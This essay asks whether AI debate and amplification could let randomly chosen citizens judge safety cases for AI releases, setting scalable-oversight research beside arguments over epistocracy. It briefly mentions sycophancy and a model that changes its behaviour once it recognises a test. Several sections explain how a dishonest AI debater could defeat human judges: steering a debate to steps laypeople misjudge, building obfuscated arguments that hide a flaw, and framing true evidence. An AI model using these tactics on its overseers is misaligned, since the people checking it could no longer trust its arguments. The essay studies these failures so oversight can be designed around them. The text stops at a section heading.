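# Could AI Debate and Amplification Make Ordinary Citizens Competent Overseers of Superhuman AI?

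## What would citizens be asked to judge, and why do some prefer experts?

Human judgement shapes most AI systems in wide use. An overseer is a person or group whose judgement trains, corrects, approves or stops an AI system, and for now most overseers work for the companies that build the systems. Two fields of research bear on whether ordinary citizens could do the job. Political philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people who know little about a decision should have a say in it. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have designed methods that aim to let people judge answers they could not have worked out alone. If those methods worked for people with no special training, they would weaken an old argument for leaving hard decisions to experts, in a field where that argument looks unusually strong.

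### Where human judgement enters, and where it fails

The best-known use of human judgement in AI is in training. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, raters compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also describes human judgement earlier, in the choice of training data, and later, in audits of AI systems and the supervision of systems in use.

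A public body could take part most easily at the approval stage. A developer that wants to release a powerful model may prepare a safety case, and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. It describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harm because it fails tests that stand in for dangerous tasks. In the second, the developer accepts that the model is capable of the harm but argues that its safeguards are sufficient, based on how they held up when a "red team" of specialists tried hard to get around them. The paper adds that more research is needed to connect red-team results to the overall level of risk.

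All of this works only as far as the overseer can tell good work from bad. A rater who misses the error in a fluent wrong answer may prefer it to a clumsy right one, and training then rewards fluency. Hiring more raters does little if they all miss the same error. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a sign of how shallow the results of current training can be. They also observe that once systems exceed human ability in a domain, raters can no longer judge whether the outputs are correct, helpful or safe. Shah and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow as the capability gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed.

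In a current example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge produced the proof with the company's model Claude and released it without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

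In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof as correct the next day, before anyone could have read it. They relied on four findings. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved was exactly the vetted statement, and several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. People therefore judged only whether the formal statement was the right one, and software checked nearly everything else. Running the software was also partly automated. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports checking all 175,187 modules of the code with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

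The experts in this episode were also judges who depended on machines, and their confidence came from the quality of those machines. Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which must approve every proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend running several checkers because trusting one piece of software is risky. He writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and a short spike of bugs turned up in the kernel and other checkers. One response was to build checkers that come with a mathematical proof of their own soundness, including one by Breitner that the community used on Alpöge's code. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof.

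A safety case is harder to treat this way. No library holds a vetted formal statement of "safe enough to release", and many steps in a safety case are test results, estimates and guesses about how people will behave, which a proof checker cannot certify. The volume of AI output is a further obstacle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output, such as the code and experiments AI systems now produce when they do AI research.

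### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits* gives two standard definitions. The older, from 2016, is about using limited human oversight effectively in training. The newer, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers the solutions, and here it means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot check unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that any such method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

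Two of the proposed methods matter most for citizens. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed the same year, splits a hard question into easier ones, which AI helpers answer so that a person can judge the whole. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as breaking hard evaluation problems into subproblems that humans can supervise and recombine. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces that baseline to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. Of the three methods, consultancy is the closest to what happens when someone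 asks a chatbot a question and has only its answer to rely on.

These remain research methods. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no documented case as of October 2026 of a leading AI company using them in production.

### A panel and a million steps

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and the law requires the consent of a panel of a hundred residents chosen by lot. The panel members are lay judges, meaning overseers with no special knowledge of the question. The company submits a safety case of a million steps, written by one of its AI systems. Some steps report test results, for instance that the model failed a set of tasks standing in for work on a biological weapon. Others are inferences, for instance that a model able to do such work would have passed. Others concern the safeguards, or the chance that the model recognised the tests as tests and changed its behaviour.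 The safety case concludes that the risk of release is acceptably low, and the panel must decide whether the argument justifies the release.

In this invented case, a single reader spending one minute on each step would need almost 17,000 hours, more than eight years of full-time work. If the members shared out the reading, each would have 10,000 steps to read, which would take about a month of full-time work. Nobody would see more than one per cent of the whole, so a flaw in how step 400 bears on step 700,000 would probably go unnoticed. Even with a day for each, a lay judge might still not know whether many of these steps were sound.

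Replacing the panel with a hundred specialists would not change the arithmetic. The specialists would understand more of the steps and have a better idea of which ones to distrust, which may matter a great deal, but they would still need help from machines. The choice is therefore between assisted citizens and assisted experts, which is easy to forget when people compare a confused citizen with a scientist assumed to know the whole literature.

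### Rule by those who know

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund proposed the word "epistocracy", from the Greek *epistēmē* (knowledge), for government by the wise. In current usage, which is a little wider, a regime is epistocratic to the extent that political power formally depends on knowledge or competence. Jason Brennan, the best-known living defender of epistocracy, gives roughly this definition in *Return of the Philosopher King?* (2016), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that excerpts a draft of his book *Against Democracy*.

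In every democracy, some people have more informal influence than others because they know more or speak better, but that alone does not make the system an epistocracy. According to Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, a system becomes one when people lose equality either in choosing their rulers or in holding them to account. He notes that on a wide definition, central banks and the European Commission already count as epistocratic institutions inside more or less democratic systems. An expert regulator with the final say on releasing AI models, answerable only to other unelected bodies, would be the same kind of institution.

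The idea that the knowledgeable should rule goes back to Plato. In *The Republic*, Socrates proposes that the one change that might reform the state is for philosophers to become kings or kings to become philosophers. Plato also describes a ship whose mutinous sailors have never seriously considered that command and skill in steering might go together, and who dismiss the true pilot as a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Brennan regards rule by philosopher kings as an extreme form of epistocracy. He agrees with Plato that such kings would rule better than a democracy, but also with Aristotle that none exist.

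John Stuart Mill proposed a milder version in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He thought everyone should have a voice in matters that concern people jointly, but not an equal one. He would have given two or more votes to people who had practised a skilled occupation for some time (he suggests three years), to graduates, and to anyone, however poor, who passed a voluntary examination. He rejected wealth as a test except as a temporary measure. He also held that the extra votes must never let the educated outvote the rest of the community, because they too would legislate for their own class.

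Brennan lists five forms that an epistocracy could take today. They translate readily to the decision about the model.

| Form | General rule | Applied to the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted suffrage | Only citizens who qualify as competent may vote or hold office | Only people who pass an examination may sit on the panel |
| Plural voting | Every citizen has a vote; the more competent have extra votes | Everyone drawn by lot sits, but an engineer's verdict counts twice |
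| Enfranchisement lottery | Nobody votes by default; a lottery picks people who can earn the vote through competence-building exercises | The lot picks the panel, whose members must complete training before they vote |
| Epistocratic veto | Democratic bodies make the laws; an expert body can block them | The panel decides, but a board of specialists can stop a release |
| Weighted voting | Everyone votes and takes a quiz, and the scores weight the votes | Each member's verdict counts in proportion to a test score |

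The panel in the example already resembles the third row. Lopez Guerra (2021) defends the enfranchisement lottery as a permissible alternative to universal suffrage, and answers fellow epistocrats who doubt that it would produce a competent electorate. The lottery picks ordinary people at random to be voters, and the exercises are supposed to make them competent. An AI system that helped panel members understand a safety case could be one of the exercises. This branch of epistocracy therefore does not need experts as rulers, provided that something can turn a random sample of the public into competent judges.

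### The competence argument

Brennan makes the case for epistocracy most directly in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. Set out for decisions like the panel's, the argument has three premises:

1. Those who hold high-stakes power over others must use it competently.
2. Many citizens are not competent on such questions.
3. It is possible to identify a more competent group, and give it the power, without doing greater harm.

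If all three hold, citizens in general should not decide the matter, or should not decide it on equal terms.

Brennan supports the first premise with a comparison to criminal juries. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, one that bases its verdict on conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. He argues that none of them has a right to be obeyed, because a verdict can take away a person's liberty or life and the defendant cannot refuse it. He then applies the same principle to governments and voters, whose decisions are also forced on people and can ruin their lives. Releasing a dangerous model would be a similar case, since it could affect people who never agreed to it.

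The principle concerns how people decide. A jury that reaches the right verdict by a bad method has still wronged the defendant, and a doctor who picks a drug by reading letters in a bowl of alphabet soup has wronged the patient even if the drug is the correct one. Likewise, a panel of assisted citizens that refused a dangerous model because one AI debater was more pleasant would fail Brennan's test, even though refusing was the right decision. High scores in an experiment are therefore good evidence of competence, but not the same thing.

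Brennan bases the second premise partly on incentives. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to spend time informing themselves. That explanation is considerably weaker for a panel of a hundred, where each member has a real chance of tipping the outcome. Brennan himself cites research suggesting that voters inform themselves better in the rare cases where their votes count. The remaining problem is panel members' inability to follow the material, even with time and good will, and debate and amplification are meant to address it.

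An example from Brennan suggests that relying on someone else's knowledge can sometimes count as competence. Sally knows nothing about the candidates in an election, but she knows that her sister is clever and reasonable and has good credentials, and she votes as her sister recommends. Brennan allows that this might make Sally a competent voter, although an examination could not easily detect her competence. A panel member who trusts an AI adviser is in Sally's position only if he or she has similarly good grounds for that trust. Sally knows something of her sister's record independently, whereas the panel member may know only how persuasive the adviser is.

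Most critics of epistocracy attack the third premise. Estlund accepts that some people would rule better than others, but objects that no way of picking them out would be acceptable to every reasonable citizen. Mill saw the same problem, and required that extra votes be given only on grounds that voters with fewer votes could understand. Brennan thinks there are good grounds to presume that some feasible form of epistocracy would outperform democracy, but he says the evidence does not yet settle the question because nobody has tried the most promising forms.

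The second premise is especially important for AI because Brennan's version excludes people from power on the grounds that they are incompetent. He agrees with Estlund that knowing more does not by itself entitle anyone to rule, just as a dietitian may know what you should eat but may not force you to eat it. If assistance made the panel competent, an argument of this kind would no longer justify excluding the panel, however much more the specialists knew. An epistocrat who held that power belongs to whoever would decide best could still prefer the specialists.

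### What the public decides and what its tools decide

For the panel, the first question is whether assistance makes lay judges competent on questions they could not have answered alone, which would refute the second premise. If it does, the second question is who then decides.

The second question is worth asking even though the panel votes, because people can have the formal right to decide without effective authority, the power to settle an outcome in practice. Brennan similarly remarks that he and Barack Obama have equal voting rights, but Obama has far more effective political power. The panel could lack effective authority without anyone breaking a rule. No member can read a million steps, so the assisting systems must choose the few that the panel will consider, put them into plain language, and treat the others as settled. The systems could influence the panel even with true evidence,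 since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that framing can shape how people interpret it.

In any reasonable design, part of the decision belongs to the panel. Its members can say which harms matter, how much risk is worth taking for what benefit, and who should bear that risk. Even a very long argument cannot settle those questions for them. They can also rule on the disputed steps that reach them. The tools handle everything in between, from splitting up the argument to choosing the disputed step, so the tool builder, meaning whoever trains, configures or runs the tools, is indirectly responsible for that work.

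How much that matters depends on whether anyone can check the tools. After Alpöge published his proof, dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and several groups ran checkers that Anthropic had not written. A panel whose only assistants came from the company seeking approval would have no comparable way to find out whether it had been shown the step that most deserved doubt.

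## How could debate or amplification help people judge what they cannot work out alone?

Panel members cannot read a million steps, but they can answer a short question or weigh ten short answers against one another. Amplification and debate combine these small judgements to answer a large question, with AI systems doing the intermediate work. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about when this succeeds. Each theorem assumes something about the judge, and the most important question here is whether a lay judge can meet that assumption.

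### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such a task well nor grade an AI system that does it, so they give the person copies of the AI system as assistants. Training runs in a loop:

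1. A person receives a hard question and writes a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The person writes another, perhaps in the light of that answer, and continues up to a fixed number.
3. The person uses these answers to answer the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the same final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
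5. The improved model becomes the assistant, and the loop starts again.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to imitate those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for the model to answer, the model learns the results, and the process repeats with harder questions. Each round adds a layer to an imaginary tree of questions. If every question splits into ten, a model trained through six layers imitates what a person would conclude with a million small answers at the bottom of the tree. To save human time, the developers also train a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers, and use it to generate training examples.

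Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. A short program did the splitting rather than a person, and the researchers say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real questions.

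With amplification, a panel member might ask copies of an AI model whether the testers gave the system under test enough attempts, or what would follow if one group of tests were worthless, and use the answers to reach a verdict. Amplification assumes that a person directing several copies of a model does better than one copy alone, though any improvement is enough for training to continue. But somebody still has to think of useful questions, and a lay judge may not know what to ask. Training also discards the tree of questions and answers. The finished model answers in one go and may reach its answer by another route, so the panel has no steps to inspect.

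### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose letting an opposing AI choose what the judge should examine. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each chooses its own answer, though both may choose the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, and developers train the systems by having them debate copies of themselves, the way programs have mastered Go.

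"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would cover beaches, seasons and every other destination, and each point would raise further considerations. The debate follows only one line of argument. If both sides argue well, that line is evidence about the whole comparison, much as one game between two strong Go players shows a novice which of them is better, although the novice could not have judged any single move.

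Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues think this needs to be tested by experiment, but they illustrate it with a game. Two players can see a photograph of a cat, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar must invent something else. Each new lie has to fit the rest of the picture. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest player reveals it. When the researchers played the game informally, they found lying extremely difficult against a player who knew the rules well.

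"AI Safety via Debate" uses an analogy from complexity theory to explain why a weak judge might be enough. The theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with their size. P contains problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to verify. PSPACE contains problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE.

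If a quick, fixed procedure H replaces the human judge and answers each question q alone, it can solve the problems in P. If an AI system may supply evidence x, the answer is "yes" whenever some x makes H(q, x) accept, and this covers NP. If an opponent may then reply with an objection y, the answer is "yes" when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Debates whose length may grow polynomially with the length of the question cover all of PSPACE, even though the judge alone could solve only problems in P.

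Debate can help by narrowing a dispute to a question the judge can answer. Suppose one debater claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million (there are 78,498). It must then state how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is also wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debaters repeat the process on that half. After twenty halvings they are disputing whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If the original claim had been true, the first debater could have given correct counts throughout, leaving the opponent no wrong count to pick.

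The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### From a million steps to one

In the release decision, one AI system, the defender, argues that the safety case is sound, and another, the challenger, argues that it is not. The defender first divides the safety case into ten claims, each resting on 100,000 steps, and argues that together they justify release. The challenger names the claim it disputes. The defender divides that claim into ten more, each resting on 10,000 steps, and the challenger chooses again. Each round reduces the number of steps in dispute by a factor of ten, so after the sixth round the disputed claim rests on a single step.

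The panel has now read sixty claims, about an hour's work at a minute each, instead of spending the 17,000 hours needed to read the whole. It still has to answer the leaf question, the small question left for the human when the splitting has finished. The panel might have to judge whether the conclusion of this argument follows: every model able to plan a certain synthesis passes at least one test in set T, this model passed none, so this model cannot plan the synthesis. A panel member can check that without knowing any chemistry. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from a proof thousands of pages long, in which a judge who has never seen the technical terms can still see that one line follows from three others. They expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand.

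If both debaters play well, the panel reaches the right verdict on the release whenever it judges the leaf correctly. The challenger can follow any flaw in the safety case down to the leaf, but if every step is sound, the challenger can only reach a sound leaf. A panel that is right about the leaf 95 times in 100 would therefore be right about the release 95 times in 100, even though the release is a question a million times larger.

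The calculation holds only if the leaf is typical, and it need not be, because a debater chose it. Suppose a safety case has a million steps and the panel would misjudge one per cent of them, or 10,000. If the case is sound, a dishonest challenger needs to find only one of these, a correct step that looks wrong to laypeople, and steer the debate there. If the case is unsound, a dishonest defender can put the flaw in a kind of step that laypeople accept. The verdict is therefore about as reliable as the panel's judgement on the worst leaf a dishonest debater can reach, and an average score on leaf questions can hide how poor that judgement is. Training rewards debaters for winning, so they may well learn to find such leaves, which is a form of judge hacking.

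In a small experiment in the same paper, debate sharply reduced a judge's errors, and those that remained were concentrated where the judge and the rules were weakest. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Shown six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debating programs that could see the whole image then took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had committed to beforehand. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time. The judge's errors had been scattered across the digits when the pixels were random, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on eight and nine, because the judge was particularly easy to convince that a five was an eight or a four was a nine. The researchers attributed this to a rule that allowed debaters to reveal only inked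 pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an eight would have had ink.

Somebody must also check that the ten claims at each level together establish the claim above them, since a defender could offer ten true statements that do not support the conclusion. The debaters must also be unable to fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. If the leaf question is whether the model failed a particular test, the panel needs the test record and some reason to think it genuine.

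### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, using physics problems that the judges could not solve themselves. They found ways to deal with several tricks, such as evasion and shifting definitions, but had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments so long and tangled that even an able critic cannot point to the faulty step.

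The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can split the argument into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one half must be false. The honest debater can prove that the conclusion is wrong, but cannot tell which half to attack without factoring the number.

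Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular case would fool anyone for long, since the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry that the trick generalises. The dishonest debater chooses a plausible sub-claim that has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong, argues that it is true and that the answer follows from it, and then defends each of these two claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the falsehood lies somewhere in a large tree of claims, and even the dishonest debater does not know where. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied.

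In the release decision, suppose one of the million steps is false and neither debater can locate it. An honest challenger can only guess, with a one in ten chance of choosing the right branch in each round and a one in a million chance of doing so in all six. The panel will almost certainly end up looking at a sound step and approve the release. Telling panel members to trust a challenger who insists there is a flaw somewhere does not help, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about a sound safety case. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the widest gap between the two sides at any leaf was about 100 against 96 per cent, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the right side. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

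They also conclude that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident in claims they could not, in a reasonable time, support with a written argument that a layperson could check at each step. The experts' confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up over years of cases. An AI system may have similar knowledge, which debate can bring to a lay panel only if somebody can lay it out as reasoning. Amplification has an equivalent weakness, described in the discussion beneath the post. A tree may include questions that the model cannot answer, and people cannot always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

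### Writing the whole argument out

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the defender write out every step in a form that a person could check, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes. The challenger predicts what a person would say about each step and names one that it disputes. The person judges only that step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

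The theorem allows for people who disagree. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and is told to leave out studies with clear flaws. The defender drops a study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a flaw in it. If the challenger objects, raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The theorem also requires that small changes in such shares have a limited effect on the final result. If no answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the overall verdict must shift by less than K points, for a modest constant K.

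The number of ratings does not depend on the length of the argument, but with the constants in the published protocol and K equal to one, a single disputed step would require about 20 million. Proofs of this kind seldom try to minimize constants, so a practical version might need far fewer. The length of the written argument is a more serious limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out so that a person could check it can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debates that split claims as they go are meant to address this problem.

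In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the number of bits a judge must read need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million bits, they put it at around 20. One debater again writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to an error. If the computation has a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a known procedure. It measures how much the judge must read, not how hard the reading is, so a lay judge could still be unable to assess those last three bits in a safety case.

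### Putting a price on doubt

The other approach still splits the defender's argument into parts but changes the challenger's task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues let the challenger assign a probability to each part without having to say which part is false. The defender must then choose a part and say whether the challenger's estimate is too high or too low, and its reward depends on the size of the error it exposes.

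When neither side can find the flaw, the challenger gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true. The defender has to guess too, so it will probably pick a true part, where the challenger's estimate is off by only a tenth. The error shrinks to a hundredth in the next round and to a millionth after six rounds, so a defender who has hidden a flaw even from itself gains almost nothing by continuing. An honest defender with a sound argument can keep pointing to the part where the challenger's estimate is furthest from the truth, until the challenger has to contradict itself or a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

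This works only for arguments that can survive a little doubt about each part, a condition the researchers call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ times ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the errors are spread evenly, each favourable study needs a one-in-four chance of being wrong before the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its parts to be true, a one-in-ten chance of error in each can make it certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10.

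An unstable argument loses, even if it is correct. An honest challenger can still beat a false argument that is unstable, so the stability condition limits how many true claims the method can establish without letting more false ones through. For a release decision, rejecting true claims is the safer error, although a panel using this method would turn down some harmless models. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, which suits training better than a single momentous decision. The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected for the July 2026 revision.

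Those three and Brown-Cohen have since removed the averaging. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the defender splits a claim into parts and answers each one. The challenger may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if that is true, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks one part at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves down a level. The challenger does not need to know which part is false. Sensitivity here is ρ, and if the claim is false, the chance of picking a false part is at least one in ρ. On every individual question, each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

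The chances multiply over six rounds. If each claim needs all ten of its parts, a single debate has about a one in a million (10⁶) chance of catching a false safety case. The panel would need around a million debates, so it might as well read the steps. If each claim needs only a two-thirds majority of its parts, the chance is at least one in 4,096 (4⁶), and about 12,000 debates would catch a false case 95% of the time. If the panel's hundred members answered every leaf question themselves, each would answer roughly 120, which would take two hours. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers.

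The bound applies to the total number of questions that the challenger and the judge ask. A challenger that could predict the panel's answers might do most of the searching alone and ask the panel only about the step where it expected a "no". That would cut the two hours to minutes, but the process would then rely on the challenger's prediction.

A safety case should therefore avoid long chains in which every link must hold, and give each important claim several independent supports. Some arguments, especially mathematical proofs, cannot take that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could formalize such parts in Lean, as Alpöge did with his proof, and use debate for the remaining empirical parts.

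### What the theorems ask of the judge

None of these results assumes that the judge understands the whole argument. They make the following assumptions about the human instead.

| Result | Assumption about the human judge | Assumption about the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | A fixed, quick procedure that never errs | Unlimited computing power and perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Gives yes-or-no answers, each with a fixed probability; these answers define what is correct | Limited computing power; can predict the answers and write out the whole argument |
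| Debate query complexity (2026) | A fixed procedure that never errs and that both debaters know | Unlimited computing power |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Gives the correct yes-or-no answer at the leaf | Limited power, with somewhat more for the challenger; an honest defender can answer every sub-question it raises |
| Sensitivity protocol (2026) | Gives the correct yes-or-no answer at the leaf; accepts a simple rule, fixed in advance, for combining parts | Limited power; an honest defender can answer every sub-question it raises |

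The second row is the most relevant to lay judges. In doubly-efficient debate, the correct verdict is whatever a long and careful process of human judgement would reach. If most of the raters in the caffeine example would miss a statistical flaw, the theorem's correct verdict is to accept the flawed study. Debate then gives the panel the verdict it would reach with more patience than any panel has, including any mistakes its members would keep making at every step. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed judges who are wrong about some set of questions as an open problem, and the revised prover-estimator paper still lists systematic human error as unsolved.

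Researchers have made some progress on handling occasional human errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show how one system can prove a result to a weak judge, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. This allows for scattered mistakes by a panel, but not for mistakes concentrated on the questions that decide the result.

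So with debate and amplification, the panel does not have to read everything, find the flaw or know the subject as well. Members must still be right about a narrow question that an opponent may have picked for its difficulty. They must also be able to tell whether a set of parts supports a conclusion, and judge how confident to be when the difference between 96 and 99 per cent matters. Finally, they must follow the rule that a debater should lose if even one of their points is refuted. Irving and colleagues expect judges to be tempted to forgive a refuted point if the same debater has also made a more moving one.

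These abilities are closer to careful reasoning than to specialist knowledge, and people have them to different degrees. Barnes and Christiano first hired judges through an online platform and got poor judgements, which they put down partly to inattention and weak critical reasoning. They then required candidates to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the problems in the debates would still be too hard for them. This test resembles an epistocratic voter examination, except that it also excluded people who knew too much. Irving and colleagues consider giving more weight to people who judge better, which is a small-scale form of plural voting, and teaching people to judge, which resembles the training in an enfranchisement lottery.

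Specialists would still have an advantage. If a specialist can reliably judge a block of a hundred steps at once, the splitting can stop after four rounds instead of six, and with a sensitivity of 4 the number of debates needed falls by a factor of sixteen. That saves a lot of time and computing, but it matters less for who may decide if a lay panel reaches the same verdict by the longer route. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity rather than the judge's limits what debate can settle. They do not know whether people are above that threshold.

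### Splitting a question about values

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask which is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong, then split each question further, into particular routes, groups of passengers, building costs and delays. Each split makes the factual questions smaller, but combining the answers takes value judgements at every level, about how to compare benefits to different people and which risks to accept. Similarly, in the release decision, debaters can break up the question of how likely a serious misuse is, but the judge must still decide, as a single question, whether that likelihood is acceptable.

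The theorems leave this judgement outside the debate. Li and colleagues require everyone to agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the parts. A panel could do this by settling its values first. For example, it might decide to refuse any model unless most of several independent lines of evidence put the chance of a mass-casualty attack below a stated level. The debaters would then argue only about whether the safety case meets the rule. This suits a panel that can say in advance how it would weigh one consideration against another, but people often cannot, because whether a risk is worth taking may depend on who bears it, whether they agreed to it and what the alternatives are. Irving and colleagues think that narrowing a debate to one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by something like addition, but they are unsure about other cases.

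Some value questions make good leaves, such as which of two harms is worse. The assumption that the human answer is correct by definition is more plausible for these questions than for a question about chemistry. Disagreement between people is harder to handle. Doubly-efficient debate treats a panel split 60 to 40 as a source that answers "yes" with a probability of 0.6, and its theorem covers only questions that the full process of judgement would decide one way more than two-thirds of the time. If a question still divided people evenly after long reflection, there would be no correct answer for the debaters to find.

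It is also unclear whether debate would improve moral judgement that starts out wrong. Irving and colleagues raise this doubt and suggest testing it on a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, measuring whether the bias changes as the debate gets longer. Christiano and colleagues hope that in amplification the model will learn people's value judgements along with their reasoning, and will eventually help to weigh the considerations too. Some of the panel's values would then affect the verdict through a model's predictions of them.

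## Do lay people judge more accurately with AI debate?

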